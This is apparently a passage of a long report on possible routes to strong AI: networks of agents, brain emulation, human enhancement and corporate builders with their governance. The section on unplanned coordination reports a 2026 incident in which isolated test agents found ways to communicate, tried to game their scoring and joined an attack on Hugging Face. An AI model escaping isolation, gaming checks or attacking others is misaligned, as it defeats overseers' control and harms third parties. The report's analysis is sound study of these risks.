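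A network of AI agents might also hire people for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a building, while the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. Tomašev and colleagues count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. If people made the plans, the result would be closer to an ordinary company with good software.

### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. It tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team that had the same tools and a similar budget for reasoning. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised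 team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct contact between members.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team (relative change) | Worst team (relative change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
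| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70% |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied greatly. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read regulatory news while others read company filings or study operations. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent has to look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object, in that order. Teams split these steps among different agents, including one that checked an inventory everyone could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

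Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help when a single agent succeeded at less than about 45% of a task set, and to hurt above that. On the two programming benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. But the evidence for the exact threshold is weak, because each case used only 20 tasks and the statistical effect behind the threshold disappears under a stricter correction for having just six benchmarks.

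If something like the rule is right, a network adds most when its members are weak, and less as they approach general ability. This counts against the idea that a network will reach general ability first. But the 45% refers to success on particular tasks, and there will always be harder ones. A network could become useful for projects that no one can complete now, even after it stops being useful for today's office work.

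Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations in the airline, retail and telecom industries. They compared a single agent with a team of three, made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that worked with the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and industry, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted the team would win, it lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

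Yang and Shi report that this team had a design fault. The orchestrator made plans without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. They built a repaired version but didn't run the full experiment on it, so the result is little evidence of how well the best possible team would perform. Still, the fault is typical of the problems that come from dividing work, because the planner lacked knowledge that a single agent would have had. The single agent also often does better in comparisons that hold computation fixed. Yang and Shi cite one by Tran and Kiela in which it was best or tied at every computation budget except the smallest.

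Larger teams bring higher costs. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of reasoning turns that a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, so doubling the team roughly triples the turns. In trials with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best in a team of seven, while a stronger one peaked with fewer. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one to eight copies of a model discussed exam questions for three rounds. With small models, teams never reliably beat a single copy. With larger ones, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as copies were added. In abstract algebra, a 72-billion-parameter model got 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. There were only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the drop from four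 copies to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. Adding meaningless text to keep every discussion equally long did not remove the pattern, which suggests that length was not the only problem.

These drawbacks may matter less in a large, sparse network, where most agents never communicate with one another, much as most people in an economy never speak to one another. Li and colleagues mention an earlier system, MacNet, in which agents passed information only along fixed connections. Its performance kept improving with the number of agents, into the hundreds or thousands, before levelling off.

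The experiments also leave the central claim of the patchwork hypothesis largely untested. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model with the same tools, whereas a patchwork would combine agents with different skills and access. Kim and colleagues did test teams of different models on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, and mixed teams that debated gained 2 points. But those teams mostly combined strong models with weak ones, rather than models with different specialties.

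### Errors in a long chain

A network that passes work from agent to agent can fail at every step. If each of k steps succeeds independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability p^k. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) applies this formula to agents that buy goods online. A purchase may have six steps, from finding suppliers to verifying delivery, and out-of-date stock lists or slow websites can make any of them fail. At 90% reliability per step, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time.

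Twenty steps at 98% succeed 67% of the time. The formula assumes that nobody notices a mistake and tries again, which is unrealistic for a well-run network. Suppose a checker examines each step, never rejects good work, and orders one new attempt whenever it finds an error. The chance of success then depends on how many errors it catches:

| Errors caught | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 2% |
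| Half | 81% | 13% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 62% |

Checking makes a 200-step project possible only if the checker is very good. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked or debated each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. A long chain of steps needs a much larger reduction. Models have since improved, but a copy of a model will still tend to miss the mistakes that model makes. In an open market, the checking agent may also belong to another firm and see only the finished result.

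### Coordination that nobody planned

An accident in July 2026 gave some evidence about much larger groups. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep each one isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Faults in the test had given many of them impossible tasks, and they began looking for other ways to get a passing score. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

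These agents developed an organisation without being given one. Within a few hours, more than 50 were sending messages. One agent became the coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of their work on to others. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents adopted shared signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments whose results would help the group. The group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone.

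Discovery, delegation and an orchestrator thus all appeared without a market or an official standard, in a group more than a hundred times larger than those in the controlled experiments. This makes an unplanned patchwork more plausible, but it doesn't show general ability, because the agents pursued one narrow kind of goal in a field they had been set to work in. No one tested how far a single agent would have got with the same amount of computation. The finer details are uncertain because the investigators had only about six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

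The group also made a large mistake together. The agents believed that OpenAI's scoring would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put enormous effort into getting around this check, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place. More than a thousand agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting the error.

### Whether a network can exceed its members

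According to Genewein and colleagues, human organisations do better than individuals because they do many things in parallel and because their members differ from one another. Copies of one model offer mainly the first advantage.

Networks of AI systems deal well with missing access, but less well with missing ability. If an agent can't see a database, another can look things up for it. If a job is too long for one model's memory, several models can each hold a part. But if no model can judge whether a research idea is worth pursuing, adding more agents probably won't help unless the skill can be broken down into easier steps. A network of models with frozen parameters has a similar difficulty with learning. It can keep records, as a firm does when staff leave, but some member still has to understand what the records mean in a new situation.

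One might also object that the orchestrator would have to be nearly general already, since it must understand a problem well enough to divide it up and recognise a good answer. The evidence for this is mixed. On web research, where the task is to find a piece of information, Kim and colleagues found that a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, for all three companies' models. The same may not be true when the task is to divide up a new scientific problem.

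The most serious difficulty is that single models are improving fast. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models had time horizons of under three hours on software tasks, which they cite as evidence that present skills are patchy. Within months of the paper's first appearance, the best model had reached at least 16 hours. A stronger model removes some of the gaps that a network would have filled, without any coordination overhead.

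Liao, Li and colleagues reply in *Agentic AI Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* that systems of agents generalise better and more efficiently than one model trained to do everything, and they offer theoretical derivations to support this. There is also a good economic argument for specialists, since using a very capable model to sort invoices would be wasteful. The economic argument explains why networks would exist alongside a strong model, but not why a network would become general before any single model did. That would require specialists to supply the last missing abilities sooner than a frontier company could train them into one system.

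A network of narrow AI systems could have general ability that none of them has alone, particularly where what is missing is private data or a machine in a factory. But the systems in the first such network seem more likely to be close to general themselves. A strong model might do most of the thinking and call on other agents for what it lacked, and people could then argue about whether the model or the network was the first strong AI.

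### A choice divided into small pieces

Each agent in a patchwork has its own developer, who decides only whether to sell to other agents as well as to people. A user decides whether an agent may spend $20 without asking. Committees and companies that maintain the protocols decide how agents identify themselves and what records they keep. None of them is deciding whether to create strong AI, and most would not think their choices had any bearing on it. Tomašev and colleagues refer to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

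Some of these choices matter more than others. A standard requiring every agent to carry the name of a responsible person would affect the whole network, while one developer's refusal would only send customers elsewhere. Whoever released a much better orchestrator might come closest to making the last decision that leads to general ability. But the release could look like a routine software update, and the developer would need to know a lot about other people's agents to foresee its effect.

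Companies that supply the underlying models would have more control. If most agents ran on models from three or four firms, those firms could limit how many agents a customer ran, or refuse to serve a network that worried them. But they would have to detect the network first, and each firm would see only the part that used its own model. They also could not restrict agents running on open-weight models.

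Tomašev and colleagues propose to create the missing point of control. Agents would trade in a market separated from the open internet and from real financial systems, and a person would verify their outputs before they affected the outside world. The market's operator could stop the market. But human checks raise the cost of every exchange, and that cost determines how fast a network grows. A rival market without the checks would be cheaper and would probably attract more agents.

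In July, OpenAI owned the machines and had launched every agent in the group, so it could shut them down and later pause some of its own training. No single owner could do that to a network of AI systems spread over thousands of firms. Its users would have to disconnect one by one, and those who went first would lose a useful service.

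## Copying or enhancing the human brain

The human brain already has the general intelligence that strong AI would need, so engineers might copy one into a computer, using whole brain emulation, instead of designing a mind themselves. They would have to do this deliberately, whereas a network of agents might become generally intelligent without anyone choosing it.

A brain emulation has to produce its behavior through the same internal processes as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

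An emulation of one accountant could not design a bridge, so a single emulation might not count as strong AI at first. But it could learn new skills as the accountant could, and its owner could run many copies and train each for a different job. Emulations of a few hundred well-chosen people would probably cover most intellectual work.

### Scan, translate, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a three-step roadmap: scanning the brain tissue, using software to translate the images into a working model, and running the model on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom think the builders would need to know how the brain's parts behave, but not how those parts together produce intelligence.

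The scan currently requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, less than a thousandth of the width of a hair. Experts at the workshop behind the roadmap broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes can already achieve this, but only for small volumes, and they show little of the tissue's chemistry. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue until synapses are visible under a light microscope, and coloured labels show where particular proteins are.

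In the translation step, software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses and identifies its type. People then correct its mistakes. The software also has to assign numbers to everything it finds, such as how strongly each synapse affects the next neuron and how that strength changes with use.

The demands of the last step depend on how much detail the model needs. Most of the workshop's participants expected one of three levels to be enough:

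| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory | H100 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | when each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 terabytes | 1,000 |
| Electrophysiology | also the voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 terabytes | 10 million |
| Metabolome | also the concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 1 million terabytes | 10 billion |

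All three figures exceed the 10^15 operations a second that may be enough to match the brain's work, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's machinery as well as its results. At the first level, memory is a bigger problem than speed. The largest GPUs of 2025 held 288 gigabytes each, so the model would fill about 28,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues also regard memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits for emulating mammal brains. At the second level, 100,000 H100s could run the model at no more than a hundredth of normal speed, so the emulated person would take more than three months to live through a day.

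Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if the second level is enough. Their calculation covers only the price of computing. For a budget of $1 million, it gives 2033 or 2068, depending on which price trend continues. A budget of $1 billion brings the later date forward to about 2049.

Brain emulation also assumes that a model can leave out the smallest details and still behave like the brain. Engineers can predict how a laser behaves without following every atom, because the small-scale events average out, but they can't do this for turbulent fluids, in which small swirls alter large ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, a model without the smallest details will go wrong, and emulation may be infeasible.

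### What the images don't show

Sandberg and Bostrom considered assigning those numbers the hardest and least understood part of translating the images. A synapse's appearance gives some clues. Synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, while those with a thin layer tend to inhibit it. The size of the packets that hold the chemical messengers narrows down which messenger a synapse uses. But in an electron microscope, active synapses look just like "silent" ones, which lack working receptors of one important type and pass on nothing until later activity switches them on.

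The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much a wiring diagram can miss. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a complete map of their connections in 1986, after 15 years of work. Forty years later, no one has produced a faithful emulation of the worm. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what researchers would predict from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

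Researchers could avoid some of the guesswork by recording a brain's activity before they slice it. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once fast enough to catch individual signals. In young zebrafish, microscopes can follow about 80% of the brain, but only about once a second. In mice, they reach about a million of the 70 million neurons, all near the surface, because tissue scatters the light. Maps of large brains will probably arrive long before matching recordings, because a preserved brain can be stored for years until it is scanned, but activity must be recorded while the brain is alive.

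Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to mammals. This is sensible, but a rule that works for flies may fail for the human cortex, and researchers would struggle to find out where it fails without recordings from human brains.

### From a fly to a person

In 2024 an international group called FlyWire published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, using images that another group had finished taking in 2018, but correcting the traces took 33 person-years. A second group has since mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly.

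The largest mouse map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS consortium began work on it in 2016 and published the main results in 2025. It first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, then imaged the same tissue and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or about 4,400 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 360 in the fly. By January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals away from the neurons. The largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, contains some 16,000 cells, of which people have fully corrected 104.

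The next table compares whole brains. The mouse's synapse count is scaled up from the sample, and the costs are calculated at $100 per neuron, roughly what recent zebrafish maps cost.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | about 230 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 440 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
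| Image data | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Share mapped so far | all | 0.2% | 0.00007% |

A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and 11,000 times the volume. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,700 times the volume. The corrections that took 33 person-years for the fly would take about 16,500 for a mouse at the same rate per neuron, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced electron microscopes. Imaging a human brain in the same time would take more than 100,000.

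Costs are falling, though. Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, so the cost per neuron has since halved roughly every five and a half years. At that rate, it would take about 70 years for the map of a human brain to cost $1 billion. If the cost halved every two years, it would take 26 years. The faster rate is conceivable, because between 2018 and 2021 better software cut the human work on each fly neuron from 11 hours to under half an hour.

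### Models built on the maps

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a working model in 2024. Each of the model's 127,400 neurons adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The group had to fit only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They set it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made the neuron that extends its feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. In experiments on feeding and grooming, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct.

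This is impressive for a model with so little biology in it, and it suggests that wiring alone determines much of what simple circuits do. But feeding and grooming are among the best-understood fly behaviours. The model's neurons stay silent until something activates them, it leaves out most chemical signalling, and it doesn't learn. Shiu is also one of the five people who wrote the 2025 report, which praises the result. The report's wish list for flies includes a model whose whole brain is active at rest, as a real fly's is.

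Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system and used machine learning to adjust the unknown values until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of the simulated neurons then responded as their counterparts do in real flies. This works because biologists know that the circuit detects motion, so the method needs some of the understanding that emulation is supposed to make unnecessary. Nobody could specify the task of a patch of human cortex as exactly.

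Models of mammal brains are much further from emulation. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail. It had no complete wiring map, so it placed connections wherever virtual fibres came close enough together. The simulated activity resembled that of living tissue in several respects. Critics replied that very different model settings can produce the same activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model works as the brain does.

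In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate brain right away. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of five species, including the worm and the fly, on ten dimensions, and found that no model scored highly on all ten.

### Which would come first?

Bostrom predicts that attempts at emulation would lead to brain-inspired AI before a faithful copy, because brain-inspired AI requires less. An emulation needs the right values for nearly everything in the brain, while an AI developer may need only one good idea, such as the rule by which the cortex learns. Anyone close to emulating a brain would have studied its parts in enough detail to come across such ideas.

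The order looks right so far, but the reason looks only partly right. Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as crude models of nerve cells, and image-recognition networks borrowed from experiments on the visual cortex of cats. Those ideas came from ordinary neuroscience, decades before anyone mapped a fly's brain. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, funded MICrONS ("Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks") partly to find better learning algorithms. The project produced an excellent map, but the large advances in AI during those years came from scaling up language models. Lately AI has helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI, because AI does most of the tracing, which makes the maps affordable. Bostrom's mechanism could still matter if Byrnes is right that the cortex runs a simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet identified.

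Robin Hanson made the best-known case for emulations arriving first, in his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* and his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. A company that wants to run an old program on a new machine can rewrite the program, or it can write an emulator that imitates the old machine. Writing the emulator is often easier, because its author doesn't have to understand the program. Hanson thought that emulating a brain would likewise be easier than designing a mind, because it wouldn't require understanding how the mind works.

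He also expected AI to be slow. When he asked experts how far their fields had progressed towards human ability in twenty years, they typically said 5% to 10%, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulations might arrive within about one. This part of his case looks much weaker after the progress of language models since 2016. The comparison with old software has held up better, and the fly model is a small example of it. But someone writing an emulator needs an exact description of the old machine, and neuroscientists don't have one for a synapse.

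Emulation could still come first if progress in AI stalled for several decades. If strong AI arrives sooner, it might then help to finish the work on emulation.

### Improving people instead

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could raise the intelligence of the next generation by testing several embryos and implanting the one with the best genetic score. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten could add about 11 IQ points, if the score captured the effect of all the common genetic variants. Real scores capture much less. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain from ten embryos at about 2.5 points. Any benefit to research would also be slow to arrive, because a child born in 2027 would not start a research career until about 2050.

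Drugs act within hours, but their effects are small. Stimulants such as modafinil mainly help people stay awake and concentrate. In a 2023 experiment with difficult packing puzzles, healthy volunteers who took stimulants tried harder but did no better.

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from electrodes in or on the brain, and some can also send signals back. They have helped paralysed people to move a cursor or speak through a computer, at 62 words a minute in one 2023 study. People normally talk at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would gain little from such a device, and implanting it would require brain surgery. Bostrom also argued that people already take in more through their eyes than they can think about, so a faster connection wouldn't remove the limit on their thinking.

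Most writers since Vinge have treated enhancement as an indirect route to strong AI, because an enhanced person still thinks at human speed and can't be copied. Smarter researchers might build strong AI sooner, or make emulation work. But AI assistants already help researchers and improve every few months, so a generation of children selected for intelligence would matter only if strong AI were still decades away.

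### Who would pay, and who would notice

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Most of the money comes from governments and charities that want to understand the brain or treat its diseases. America's National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a five-year, $150 million programme in 2023 to develop tools for mapping brain connections, while LeCun's start-up alone has nearly seven times as much money. One of the programme's largest projects, a $33 million Harvard-led plan to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, apparently suffered when the NIH changed its priorities in 2025, though the technical work seems to have continued with other support.

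Smaller organisations are trying to lower the cost of mapping brains. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, makes neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell even when there is a gap between them. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. If the method works for whole brains, people would have far fewer tracing errors to correct.

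The report estimates that a full mouse emulation programme would cost between about $100 million and a few billion dollars. A government, a large AI company or a single billionaire could pay for that, so the lack of a programme is due more to low interest than to insufficient money. Sandberg and Bostrom expected large investors to wait for convincing demonstrations, a plausible path to profit and secure ownership of the results. Zanichelli and colleagues think a working mouse emulation would probably persuade such investors. Money can then buy more microscopes and computers, but it does less to speed up the basic neuroscience.

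This route also needs the consent of the person whose brain is cut up and scanned. A terminally ill volunteer might give it in the hope of surviving as a copy. Copies of that one person could make up a workforce of millions, and whoever held the scan would decide how many to run and what work they did.

Outsiders could easily follow most of the progress toward emulating a human brain, because the work would require halls full of microscopes and storage for more than two billion terabytes of images, and emulations of insects and mice would probably come first. In 2014, Bostrom was confident enough of such warning signs to rule out human emulation for about fifteen years. The last step could be much less visible. If a complete scan of a human brain were already in storage and computers were fast enough, the only thing missing might be a rule for how synapses behave. A small team that found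 the rule could then turn the stored images into a working mind without buying any microscopes.

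## Private companies as the builders

As of the end of 2026, companies are the most likely builders of strong AI, though this was much less obvious ten years earlier. Investors pay them enormous sums to scale up models and automate AI research, while nobody has yet funded a programme to emulate a human brain.

### From dozens of projects to a few large firms

In 2017 Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, published a survey in which he found 45 projects trying to build AGI, in 30 countries and mostly at companies and universities. Most were small or medium-sized. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a research programme with European Union funding. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and counted 72 active projects in 37 countries. A professor with two students counted as one project, just as DeepMind did, so the totals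 made the field look more open than it was.

Very few of those projects could pay for a frontier model now. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The National Science Foundation, which funds American university research in nearly every science, had a budget of about $9 billion for all of 2024. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June.

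Anthropic has long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of this falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it can meet these commitments only if its revenue continues to grow quickly or investors cover the difference.

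Companies have a similar advantage in chips. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, while JUPITER, Europe's fastest public supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has about 24,000, shared by many research groups. The gap in staff is smaller but still large. Anthropic's reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the past twelve months implies an average of more than 5,000 employees. Even a very large university computer science department has only a few hundred professors, and they work on many subjects besides AI.

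Unlike universities, the American federal government, which spends about $7 trillion a year, could outspend any of these companies. But no government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model itself. The companies would lose some of their advantage if a government did so, or if someone found a cheap new method. Until then, whether strong AI is built depends on the decisions of a few firms.

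### Who can say no

Investors make the first decision, which is whether to fund a company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and that the sale raised a record $81 billion. The buyers got very little control. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question. A founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing without losing that vote. Outside investors can refuse to buy shares and can sell those they own, but they can't order the company to start or stop a training run.

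Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake that is supposed to hold the company to its public mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would run the company only after enough founders had left. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

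The developer next decides when to begin training. Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026 but moved the start to January 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the law he wants. The delay was meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期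 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Anthropic set the original date, moved it, and will itself judge when the conditions for starting have been met.

Anthropic has also delayed the third step, internal use, by pushing back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, both for internal and commercial launches. This is plausible, since Anthropic's own staff are among the people who gain most from a better model. No customer was waiting for that model and no regulator had to approve it, so outsiders learned of the delay only because Amodei chose to mention it.

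GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case for the last step, release. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the model's rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The researchers had no formal veto, but they had run the tests and understood the results better than the managers did. A manager who overrules such researchers risks losing them to a competitor or having them take their objections to the press.

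Employees can also prevent a company from stopping its AI work. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but upholding the decision could have left the company with almost no staff. A board that ordered an end to a promising training run might face the same difficulty, especially if the employees owned shares.

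Many companies have also written down in advance when they would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These policies typically name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will put in place if a model gets close to having them. The policies can delay or restrict a model's release, as happened with Astra.

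The wording often leaves the company a great deal of freedom, though. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these policies and gave every company less than 25% for how it defines the risk it will tolerate. Many limits depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies also say that they "may consider" an important safeguard, which does not commit them to using it. Companies can usually change these policies too, because they write them themselves.

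### Months of internal use

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Outsiders knew something about Mythos because METR tested an early version. But METR estimates that time horizons double every 131 days, so a four-month delay can leave the public nearly one doubling behind the best model in existence, even when the developer is fairly open about it.

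A company with strong AI would have several reasons to wait before releasing it. The model could do research for the company, and serving customers would take chips away from that research. Release also helps competitors, who can train their own models on the released model's answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI developers who train their models on Claude's answers. A company can avoid this by keeping its best model to itself. Fear of misuse would also give it a respectable public reason to do so.

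A firm that owes about $100 billion a year for computing, however, can't keep its best model secret for long unless it can earn as much by using the model as by selling it. There is also a good chance that one of its thousands of employees would talk. It therefore seems quite likely that a firm could keep a model secret for several months, but much less likely that it could do so for several years.

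The law would do little to shorten the period. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards that describe their models' abilities and risks. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. California's, passed in 2025, requires a public report only when a developer releases a new frontier model, so a model kept inside the company does not trigger one. The largest developers must also send the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. The public has no right to see those summaries. A few California officials might therefore read about the dangers of a strong AI before anyone else outside the company, though the law does not require the company to tell them that it has built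 one.

Disclosures required by securities law are another source of information. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, dates from 26 October, five weeks before Amodei announced the delay in pretraining. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its list of risks for investors. A company that misleads its investors about such things can be sued, which makes the statement more credible than a blog post. But a prospectus describes what could hurt the share price, so investors can learn from it that a model is late without learning what the model can do.

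Amodei has proposed two remedies. The first is to have independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. In his September essay, he admitted that Anthropic's own risk reports run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls this the most important sentence in the essay. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but according to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators have had less than full access, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. The second remedy is a law requiring a risk assessment when a company starts to train a new frontier model, and again when it starts to use one internally. Legal duties now apply mainly at release, although training and internal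 use may matter before then.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the pressure on competing developers in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper from 2013. Several teams are trying to build the first strong AI, and whoever succeeds first wins outright. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but this makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The model has four variables:

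- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that differences in skill matter more than cutting corners.
- **s** is the amount of safety the team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster.
- **e** is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much a team dislikes the thought of somebody else winning.
- **n** is the number of teams.

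The team with the highest c − s wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. When the enmity e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others choose.

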